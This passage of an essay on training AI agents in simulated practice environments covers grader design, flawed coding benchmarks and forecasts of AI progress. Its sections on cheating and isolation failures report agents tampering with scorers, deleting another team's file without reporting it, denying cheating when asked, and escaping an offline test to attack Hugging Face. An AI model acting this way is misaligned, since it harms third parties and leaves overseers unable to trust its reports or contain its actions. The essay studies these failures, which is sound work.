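Barber and Denain, writing in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, drew on interviews with 18 people at AI labs and at companies that build practice environments. One environment they describe is a copy of the holiday-rental site Airbnb, with realistic listings, prices and filters. The agent's task is to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates. It reads a structured description of the page and clicks or types, and the copy returns the next page. A program called a grader compares the agent's answer with the correct one. The developer can then reset the copy and run the task again, or run hundreds of copies at once.

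For coding, the environment is often a real project as it was just before somebody fixed a bug. The agent can edit files and run commands, and the grader runs the project's tests, so the task can be fully simulated.

During training, the model attempts each task many times. One common method rates each attempt against the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the group's average and standard deviation. Training makes the choices in an attempt more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If one attempt in 64 passes, its $A_i$ is 7.9 and each failure's is −0.13. If all 64 fail, their scores are the same, so the group provides no training signal.

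Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model already passes at least 2 or 3% of the time. If the model passes a task 2% of the time, a group of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of containing a success. At 0.1%, the chance is 6%, so the task is nearly useless for training.

The research firm SemiAnalysis credits this kind of training with a large share of recent progress. SemiAnalysis says OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months OpenAI's models improved only through work done after the initial training on text, including much more reinforcement learning. This supports premise 2, although the later training also included methods other than practice.

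### What labs pay for

SemiAnalysis puts the price of a website copy at about $20,000 and says OpenAI has bought hundreds, which would come to several million dollars. More accurate copies cost more, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as the messaging service Slack. Each task usually costs between $200 and $2,000.

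The computing can cost more than the task. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens (word fragments) each, at $15 per million tokens:

$$64 \times 0.5 \times \$15 = \$480$$

If a lab uses the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400. Mechanize sells environments and wants labs to pay for better ones, but readers can substitute their own numbers.

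Estimates of total spending on environments vary widely. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic was considering spending more than $1 billion on them over the next year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimated Anthropic's actual spending at tens of millions of dollars a year, likely to grow three- to fivefold into 2026, which would bring it to a few hundred million at most. Even $1 billion would be small compared with spending on computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026.

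Labs could therefore afford far more expensive copies if accuracy were the main obstacle. But the interviewees worried most about reward hacking, and said the hardest part of expanding was checking task quality as the number of task writers grew. Chakra Labs' *RL Environments are Worthless* argues that labs are really buying tasks that are difficult, realistic and hard to cheat on, and that a photo-realistic copy of Slack is only a way to deliver them. Chakra Labs sells tasks, so it has an interest in this view, but the view fits what the labs' own researchers said.

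Inaccurate copies do cause trouble. One lab researcher told Barber and Denain that many suppliers have AI write a buggy website that is useless for practice. Real sites also change without notice, and some block or hinder agents. TinyFish, which works on web agents, points out that Amazon has blocked most of them, while a copy of a business tool "sits still and lets the agent practice". Better copies and more frequent updates could narrow the gap between copies and real sites, but TinyFish argues that even a perfect copy would not fix a wrong reward.

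### Tests that reject correct code

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding tasks from open-source Python projects. The agent sees the project's code and a description of the problem, but not the tests that will grade its fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

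In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the task description. A correct solution that used any other name would fail before the tests had checked anything.

In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description never mentioned. For example, the original programmer had fixed three faults in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The description mentioned only one, but the tests checked all three, so models often fixed that one and still failed.

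About 82 of the full 500 tasks (16%) are flawed. An agent that always wrote correct code but couldn't guess hidden requirements might score only about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left the benchmark little room to measure further improvement.

Some models met the hidden requirements anyway, because they had been trained on the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning shows that it had memorized a parameter called `edit_only` from the project's later release notes. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions from memory.

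OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks are broken too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By that estimate, a model that passed every sound task would score only about 70% from those tasks, so the leading model must also have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete fix passes, and others have requirements that a model can meet only by guessing well or remembering the answer.

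The errors in both benchmarks were in the tests used to verify fixes, not in the programs, which ran exactly as their code specified. Training on such tests would discourage some correct fixes and encourage some incomplete ones.

### Changes a maintainer would accept

The maintainer of an open-source project decides which changes to merge into the official code. A maintainer may reject a change that passes every test because it duplicates existing code, ignores the project's conventions or will be hard to maintain. The coding company Cognition built a benchmark based on that judgement. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, the first version has 150 tasks, and experienced maintainers spent 40 hours on each, or 6,000 hours in total. Cognition reports that the benchmark's rate of wrongly accepting bad changes is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's.

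More than 20 maintainers worked on Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which is harder than the first version. Its prompts deliberately leave some requirements unstated. For example, a prompt may describe a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, and the agent should fix both. A change scores 0 if it fails any blocking criterion, meaning one a maintainer would insist on. Changes that pass all of these earn points on a weighted list of criteria.

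| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |

These results are from October 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1%, in the comparison Anthropic published with the model in November. A change that meets every blocking criterion can still lose points, so the share of changes that meet them all is at least as high as the score.

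Cognition made SWE-2 by giving Kimi K3, an open model, more reinforcement learning (Cognition, *Introducing SWE-2*, 2026). Kimi K3 had already had a lot of this training on coding, but the table shows that the extra practice raised its score by about six points on both versions of the benchmark. SWE-2 led Grok 4.7 on the easier version but trailed it on the harder one, which suggests that success at well-specified tasks doesn't fully carry over to tasks with unstated requirements. Cognition trained the model and wrote both tests, so an outside comparison would be stronger evidence.

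Tests of ordinary office work support the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the organisation tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its staff, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

### How often agents cheat

Coding agents have many opportunities for reward hacking. They may change the tests, look up a published solution, or search the project's history for a later version that contains the fix. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it solution contamination when an agent uses information that would not exist in the real situation, such as a fix that had not yet been written.

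In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. It includes the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the other rates, including 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

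Gray Swan counts cases where an agent tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. A grader that checked only the free space would have given the agent full marks.

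With only 25 scenarios, small differences between models could be due to chance. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5, which also averaged 4.1%, is 1.2% to 7.8%. But chance can't explain the difference between 1% and 60%. Since all the agents faced the same scenarios, that difference must come from the models, so a developer can reduce cheating without building a perfect environment.

The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all five models it tested on cybersecurity tasks (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't their targets and probed the testing software for answers. Most of the models would not admit to cheating when the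 researchers asked. These rates can't be compared directly with Gray Swan's, because the tasks and the definition of cheating were different.

Even a low rate of cheating matters in training, especially on hard tasks. If a model solves a task honestly in 2% of attempts and fools the grader in 0.8%, cheats make up 29% of the successes it learns from. If it solves a harder task in only 0.2% of attempts and cheats as often as before, they make up 80%. Training reinforces whatever passes, so rare cheats can become common. A wide search similarly found the one candidate in 10,000 that triggered a bug.

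Agents can also pick up cheating from one another without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. After being told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of those who saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Of those who saw an AI reviewer reject a cheat, 34% still cheated, about the same as the first-round rate. On a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, 70% of agents who had earlier seen a successful cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those who had seen an empty record. The comparisons between groups are more informative than the 33% rate, which is a poor guide to ordinary use because the instruction about visible tests practically invites cheating.

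Developers have to find cheats before they can remove them from training. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This avoids relying on human inspectors or other language models, both of which make mistakes. The benchmark measures an agent's tendency to cheat, but it can't find loopholes that developers left by accident.

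### Simulated customers

Much office work consists of dealing with people, and Barber and Denain report growing interest in environments where an agent has a long exchange with a user. In τ-bench, a benchmark from the company Sierra, a second language model plays the customer. It might be instructed to exchange a pair of shoes, to mention the order number only when asked, and to accept a refund if the right size is out of stock. The agent being tested has a rulebook and tools to read and change the shop's database. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with what it should contain.

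This gives an automatic score to work that would otherwise need a human judge. It also allows repeated trials, which reveal how reliable an agent is. If an agent handles a request correctly with probability $p$ each time, and the trials are independent, the chance that it gets all of $k$ trials right is

$$p^k$$

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. A shop with thousands of customers would care about both numbers.

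In a simulation of customer service, the database is easy to reproduce exactly, so most of the error comes from the simulated customer. Suppose an AI agent succeeds with 90% of customers who give clear answers and 50% of those who misremember the order or change their minds. If 10% of simulated customers are difficult in this way, the agent scores 86%. If 40% of real customers are difficult, its actual success rate is 74%. A developer choosing between agents could also pick the wrong one, since an agent that is slower with clear requests may be better with confused people.

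The simulated customer can make mistakes, like the simulated drivers who swerved into Gigaflow's path. If the language model playing the customer fails to request the refund it was supposed to want, the database ends up wrong and the agent fails the task. An agent that practises against such a customer for long enough may also learn phrases that reliably work on that particular model but irritate people. To detect this, a developer has to give the same requests to real customers and compare both the success rates and the ranking of agents. This comparison is slow and costs money, and it has to be repeated whenever the simulated customer or the agents change much.

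### Keeping a live service running

Programmers can usually check code quickly by seeing whether it compiles and passes its tests. Production engineers, who keep online services running, rarely get such quick feedback. A change that looks harmless today may cause a failure next month under heavier traffic, and the engineers may argue for days about the cause. The service also has to be fast, cheap to run and secure at once, so a single pass-or-fail result omits much of what matters.

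Developers could train an agent to diagnose failures in a software service using records of past ones, but a well-run service may have only a couple of dozen serious failures a year. Causing failures on purpose would provide more examples, but it risks harming real users. The remaining option is to simulate the service, with its servers, queues and connections, and inject faults. Because the developers know which fault they injected, the simulator can score the agent's diagnosis exactly.

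Small errors in such a simulator can matter a great deal when a service is busy. In the simplest standard model of a queue, a server that can handle $\mu$ requests a second and receives $\lambda$ takes an average of

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

seconds to answer, including the wait. With 95 requests a second and a capacity of 100, the average is 0.2 seconds. A simulator that puts the capacity at 105 predicts 0.1 seconds. An error of 5% has halved the delay, and an agent trained there would add servers too late.

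Failures missing from a simulator are a bigger problem than wrong numbers in it. In 2017 a mistyped command at Amazon removed more servers than the engineer intended, including some that other parts of its storage service depended on, and took down a large part of the web. A simulator built from known failures would probably not have included that chain of events. Varying the number of servers or the amount of traffic wouldn't have added it, just as varying a drone's mass can't produce turbulence. Software also changes every week, unlike the physics of a table tennis ball, so an accurate simulator soon goes out of date.

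The score must be chosen carefully here too, because the easiest way for an agent rewarded for stopping alerts quickly to succeed is to switch them off. A better score would be based on whether users can still reach the service, which a simulator can check for any failure it contains. Practice could therefore teach an agent to handle familiar failures, such as expired certificates and full disks, long before it can handle new kinds.

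### When practice reached real systems

A practice environment limits the damage an agent can do only if it is isolated from the outside world. In 2026 that isolation failed several times. In July, OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be offline and attacked Hugging Face, which runs a site for sharing AI models and had nothing to do with the test. The attack resulted from reward hacking. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer.

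Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that a UK safety evaluation found agents based on the two companies' models had taken unauthorised actions online. The AI Security Institute also described a task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model kept trying, and it wrote and ran code that contacted internet services outside the institute, which set off a security alarm. The institute found no damage and tightened its defences. In October, agents in another company's evaluation tried exploits on Epoch AI's website.

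*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, describes tests in which its models broke into real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their environment was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

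Practice in simulators could plausibly encourage this behaviour, but these incidents don't prove that it did, since the models had also received false information about where they were. Resetting a simulator undoes any damage an agent does, so the agent isn't penalised for it unless the grader checks for damage. Faisal also describes research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

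An agent can have reason for caution without being certain that a system is real. If it thinks there is a 5% chance that the system is real, an attack isn't worth it whenever the real harm would be more than 20 times the benefit of completing the task. The harm of breaking into a stranger's computer is easily more than 20 times the benefit of finishing a test.

The more accurate a simulated environment is, the harder it is for an agent to tell it from a real one. An agent can't distinguish a perfect copy of a website from the real site. Developers therefore need barriers that work whatever the agent believes, such as a test machine with no physical connection to the internet.

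## What the pattern implies for forecasts of AI progress

Some forecasters expect AI to surpass people at nearly every task, as it did at chess. Others expect progress to slow on tasks that nobody can simulate. They disagree mainly about how much real-world data an accurate simulator needs, whether AI can help collect it, and what would still hold AI back if the simulator were perfect.

### Whether simulation can replace real-world data

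The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks chess has misled people about AI. In *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (Understanding AI, 2023), he argues that better algorithms and more computing power can always improve a chess program, because the rules are simple and nothing is hidden. He says that inventing a technology or running an organization depends more on knowledge, which people often gain by slow trial and error, as when Thomas Edison tested 1,600 materials for the filament of his light bulb. Lee applies the same reasoning to simulators in *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*. He writes that collecting real data is "an essential precondition for creating a realistic simulation", so simulation can't remove the need for it.

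The cases in earlier sections confirm that simulators need real data, but the amount varies widely. Learned weather models trained on 40 years of global records, while Swift's simulator, which started from known physics, needed only 50 seconds of flight data. The amount depends on how much the known equations leave unexplained and how varied the simulated situations are.

Lee also suspected that AI would level off near human ability on many tasks once it had absorbed what people know, just as a physics student who has read the best 20 textbooks gains little from another 180. AI has since proved mathematical theorems that no person had proved. This fits Lee's distinction between chess and the rest of the world, because a proof checker can test new ideas, which textbooks can't do, but it means that a field as demanding as mathematics belongs with chess.

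Lee argued mainly against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom told him in an interview that a smarter designer would need less trial and error. Such a designer could avoid structures that work only if some quantity is exactly right and choose ones that tolerate uncertainty, much as Lego bricks click together without anyone measuring them.

Hassabis (2024) is more optimistic about accurate simulators. In his Nobel lecture, he conjectured that a learning algorithm on a non-quantum computer can efficiently discover and model any pattern "that can be generated or found in nature". If "generated" includes anything a machine can produce, the conjecture conflicts with modern cryptography. If a device encrypts numbers with a secret key and the encryption is secure, no efficient algorithm can predict the next output from earlier ones.

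The conjecture is more plausible when limited to natural patterns, but learning them still requires measurements. Suppose a process has 20 on/off switches. If their effects simply add up, 21 exact measurements are enough to predict every combination, which takes three weeks at one measurement a day. If every combination behaves in its own way, all $2^{20}$ of them, about a million, have to be measured, which takes almost 2,900 years at the same rate. Hassabis is in effect betting that nature is mostly like the first case. Even then, somebody has to run experiments that flip the switches, because existing records alone may fit several different simulators, as the leaning robot's records did.

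### Agents that write simulators

AI has already made one part of building a simulator, writing the program, much faster. In *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026) had a coding agent rewrite existing simulators to run faster. One of them, a Pokémon battle simulator with over 100,000 lines of code, ran at 681 steps a second during training, and the agent's version ran at 15.2 million. People wrote only the instructions and the structure of the tests.

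Good tests were essential. When the agent rewrote the half-cheetah, a simulated running body, at first it could only compare whole runs of the old and new versions. After 42 attempts it still hadn't found its mistakes, such as a wrong sign in one of the forces. When it could also test each component, it needed five attempts. The match still wasn't exact. Policies trained in the new version averaged 1,026 there and 1,133 in the reference simulator. The difference of 107 exceeds the margin of 100 that Karten and colleagues had set for treating the two as equivalent, although they count it as a pass.

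These tests compare one program with another, and an agent can run the reference simulator as often as it likes. Agents do much worse when they have only a recording of the real world. *Video2World* (Tang, Zhang et al., 2026) gave nine agents videos of people and robots handling objects. For each video, the agent had to rebuild the scene in a physics simulator and program a robot to do the same task there. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.1, wrote a program that ran in 93% of cases, but the robot completed the task in only 25.5%. For six of the nine agents, the robot completed the task less than 5% of the time. Reconstructions made with human help and extra information about the scenes reached 58.8%.

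Scenes with more accurate shapes didn't always work better. GPT-6 Astra's average error in object size was 1.6 cm, compared with 2.8 cm for Fable 5.1, yet Astra's robots completed only 10.7% of the tasks. A video can show where a drawer is without showing how hard it is to pull. Some of the failures may come from the robot's program instead of the scene, since the success rate depends on both.

Agents may also fail to notice that a simulator is wrong. *Revisiting the "Push-T" Robot Manipulation Task with Agentic Robotics* (2026) warns that coding agents typically treat the simulator they receive as a complete specification of the task, so they may exploit details of its contact forces that don't hold for a physical robot. According to *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (2026), it is an open question whether checking that a simulation builds and runs catches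 the kinds of errors agents make.

### Correcting a simulator with measurements

*Calibrating* a simulator means adjusting its numbers until its output matches measurements. A language model can do this, but only after someone has measured the real system. In *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models* (2026), the model reads a description of the simulator and the results of earlier attempts, then proposes new values and gives a reason for them.

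In *RoboBuilder*, Nehme, Nam and colleagues (2026) tested the whole process at MIT. Coding agents designed small motorised robots from a stock of about 3,000 parts that fit together like toy bricks. Each robot had to cross an obstacle, such as a wall, a gap or a hanging rope, by following a fixed program without sensors. The first simulator relied on public data about the parts. The researchers built 15 designs that had succeeded in this simulator, and none crossed the real obstacle in 44 total tries.

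An agent, Claude Opus 5.5, then corrected the simulator. It asked the researchers for simple measurements, such as the load at which a joint comes apart, and they took them. One type of pin could hold a torque of only 4.5 newton-millimetres, not the 24.5 used in the simulator. The agent also compared videos of real and simulated runs and added missing effects, such as gears that slip and joints that peel apart. It kept a change only if the simulator then matched the videos used for fitting and remained accurate on others set aside for checking.

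Of 86 new designs that passed in the corrected simulator, 57 crossed the real obstacle in at least one of up to three tries. The two rates aren't strictly comparable because these designs were different from the first 15, but the rise from zero to two-thirds is too large to be due to chance.

Agents ran 16,427 simulations during the project, while people spent about 240 hours building 135 robots by hand, including repairs and testing. Agents could choose the measurements and rewrite the code, but people did all the physical work. Faster programming wouldn't shorten those 240 hours, though choosing more informative measurements might.

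The project also tests Bostrom's reply almost literally. The parts did click together, but the first designs still failed. Designing for uncertainty later worked better. The agents watched films of 18 robots that had failed in reality on the two easier difficulty levels, then tried to redesign the robots. Each new design had to succeed in at least three of five simulations with randomly altered motor strength and other values. Thirteen of the 18 then crossed. But the agents had just seen what went wrong on the same course, so they were still relying on trial and error. Nehme and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the redesigns, but did not measure how much the further corrections to the simulator contributed.

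### Slow experiments and slow institutions

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei argues that other factors would limit even an extremely intelligent AI, much as a shortage of planes limits an air force with plenty of pilots. He lists five: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, human constraints such as laws, and the laws of physics. Simulator accuracy isn't on the list, but missing data and complexity often make simulators inaccurate, and an accurate simulator would let an agent avoid slow experiments.

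The speed of experiments is a strong rival to simulator accuracy as the next bottleneck, because thinking faster doesn't make cells grow faster. If a project needs $N$ experiments one after another, each taking time $e$, with time $t$ to interpret the result and choose the next, the total is

$$T = N(e+t)$$

Suppose each of Edison's 1,600 tests had taken three days, followed by a day of thought. The series would have lasted 17.5 years. An AI that thought instantly would have cut that to 13 years. If it also chose its tests well enough to need only 100, it would have finished in 300 days. A forecast therefore depends much more on how far AI can reduce the number of experiments than on how fast it thinks. Running tests in parallel also helps, but only if they don't depend on one another's results.

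Amodei expects large savings of this kind in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering cells, drives more than half of the field's progress. With many more talented researchers, he thinks, such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast. His example is CRISPR. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes in general. Amodei's argument is the best answer to Lee, because new measuring tools increase the supply of data. But missed opportunities are easy to identify afterwards. In 1990, CRISPR was one of many curiosities that a biologist could have spent years on, and most of the others led to nothing comparable.

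In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect the pace at which AI transforms society to depend more on human and organizational change than on AI's abilities. They cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers. But they don't treat institutions as fixed. In medicine, they ask what prevents researchers from testing drugs on computers, so a better simulator could itself ease an institutional limit.

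Their view allows for very fast progress in what AI can do. A forecaster therefore needs two dates, one for when AI can do a task reliably and one for when people let it. The view would look weaker if hospitals and regulators began adopting new systems within months after those systems passed realistic tests.

### General models and direct experience

A model with enough general knowledge may need little or no practice in a simulator of the task. Nehme and colleagues provide good evidence for this by comparing general-purpose models with search methods that used the same simulator. The four models together solved 39 of 40 tasks at the easiest level. Random search and an evolutionary algorithm solved none with a similar number of simulations, and at most a fifth with ten times as many. The search methods kept producing vehicles with wheels or tracks, while the models produced designs with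 legs, long arms and devices for gripping a rope.

General knowledge did not replace the simulator, though. When models had to submit a single design without testing it, the best one solved only two of 30 tasks. With the simulator, Opus 5.5 needed a median of 8.5 simulations to succeed, compared with AlphaZero's 21 million games of Go. An agent that needs only ten attempts can use a simulator that takes an hour per attempt. General knowledge may therefore make a simulator's speed less important and its accuracy more important, which would strengthen premise 4.

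Such knowledge is also uneven. Hong points out in *The Eon of Simulation* that people have recorded much more video than data about actions and the older senses, such as touch. A model trained on these records may learn what a jar looks like but little about how its lid feels when the thread catches.

AI systems could also learn directly from the real world, as Silver and Sutton propose. Real-world experience has no simulator error, and a system in use encounters the situations that matter to its users. If a fault occurs on average once in 10,000 hours of work, a robot that works ten hours a day encounters it about once every three years, but a fleet of 1,000 such robots encounters it about once a day. A company with a large fleet could therefore learn about rare events that nobody thought to simulate.

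But someone has to buy the first thousand robots, and they have to be safe enough to make mistakes around people. Hong also rejects the idea that deploying a system without simulation is a shortcut. When mistakes have serious consequences, simulator accuracy could be the bottleneck until there is a useful product, after which the system could learn from real experience instead. A company can start with real users if mistakes do little harm, as in recommending films.

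### Deciding what counts as success

Even with a perfect simulator of a school, people would still have to decide which results are good. This could be the most lasting bottleneck, because greater accuracy doesn't remove it.

The February 2025 essay *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* makes much the same argument as Wei's law and adds that the tasks people still do better than AI are increasingly hard to measure. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading agents wrote.

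The rejections are evidence of a gap between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks, but one round of tests can't show that the gap is growing. The gap could also grow while AI improves rapidly at both kinds of task. If AI's score rose from 50% to 95% on checkable tasks and from 10% to 40% on open-ended ones, the gap would grow from 40 points to 55 even though the open-ended score had quadrupled. A forecaster who wants to know when AI will write good papers should therefore track the reviewers' verdicts from year to year instead of the gap.

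### A forecaster's procedure

Before predicting when AI will master a task, a forecaster can ask five questions:

1. Are the rules fully known, or does someone have to measure part of them?
2. How many attempts can an agent make in a day, and does it succeed often enough to learn from them?
3. Can a program score the result, and would experts accept its verdict?
4. How differently do the same policies or designs perform in the simulator and in reality?
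5. What does one more real trial cost in time, money and risk?

The question with the least favourable answer gives a first guess at the bottleneck. If nobody has measured the gap in question 4, a high score in simulation is only weak evidence of performance on the real task, and the forecast should cover a wide range of dates.

**Designing a small machine.** In *RoboBuilder*, the laws of motion are known but the grip of a tyre is not. Attempts are cheap, and the score is clear, because the robot must reach the goal in time and stay upright there for five seconds. The published rates give these counts for the four models together:

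| Difficulty | Tasks | No design passed in simulation | Passed in simulation only | Crossed in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 40 | 1 | 9 | 30 |
| Level 2 | 40 | 12 | 9 | 19 |
| Level 3 | 40 | 21 | 11 | 8 |

At level 1, nine of the ten failures appeared only in reality, so simulator accuracy was the main problem. At level 3, only 11 of the 32 failures did. In the other 21, the agent couldn't find a design that worked even in the simulator, so a better designer would probably help more than a better simulator. Some designs that failed in the simulator might have worked in reality, but nobody built them. When each of the four models designed one robot for all ten level-1 obstacles, two of the robots crossed six obstacles in reality but only five in simulation.

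Real trials are quick here, since a typical design takes about 80 minutes to assemble. A forecaster could reasonably expect agents to become reliable at easy machines of this kind soon, with people or robots building a few prototypes. The forecast would be very different for an equally simple pump that has to run for ten years, because engineers would need years, or a trustworthy accelerated test, to find out whether it wears out.

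Manufacturers often pay an engineering office for a program that simulates a particular motor or magnet. *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (Frochte and Schmidt, 2026) tested 16 language models on this job. Each received a description of a device and some measurements, and had to build the program from standard physical components. Four of the five devices were simulated, and the fifth was a real switching magnet.

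The physics is known, but the description may leave out something important, such as friction. Agents can run their programs as often as they like, and a program can score the fit. If the measurements contain noise of size $\sigma$ and the model adds an independent error $b$, the typical difference between the model and the measurements is $\sqrt{\sigma^2+b^2}$. Frochte and Schmidt accepted a model if this difference was at most $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, so the model's own error was no larger than the noise. Two of the 16 language models met this threshold on all four simulated devices in every run, while seven never met it.

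Experts may not accept that score. One agent's model of a battery-driven motor matched every measurement the agent had received to within 1.03 times the noise, and it met the required accuracy on five experiments that no agent had seen. But the simulated motor took in 31.4 kilojoules of electrical energy and delivered 59.2 kilojoules of mechanical energy, which is impossible. A motor of this type has one constant that links voltage to speed and torque to current, but the agent had fitted it as two separate numbers. More measurements of the same kind would not have exposed the error, because other wrong values in the model compensated for it.

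Such models may fail when the device changes. On one task, the data did not determine the type of friction, and only six of 19 models stayed accurate when the researchers altered the device. A large part of the model's purpose is to replace prototypes, each of which can cost a manufacturer far more than another simulation.

A forecaster should therefore expect agents to match measured curves routinely before clients can trust their models for new designs. Part of that delay may be easy to remove. The nine better language models failed 58 runs on the simulated devices, and in 39 of those the agent delivered a model that did not match even the data it was fitted to. When the researchers stated the required accuracy in the instructions for some of these tasks, more models passed. Comparing the motor's energy input with its output takes one more simulation and would have caught the impossible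 motor.
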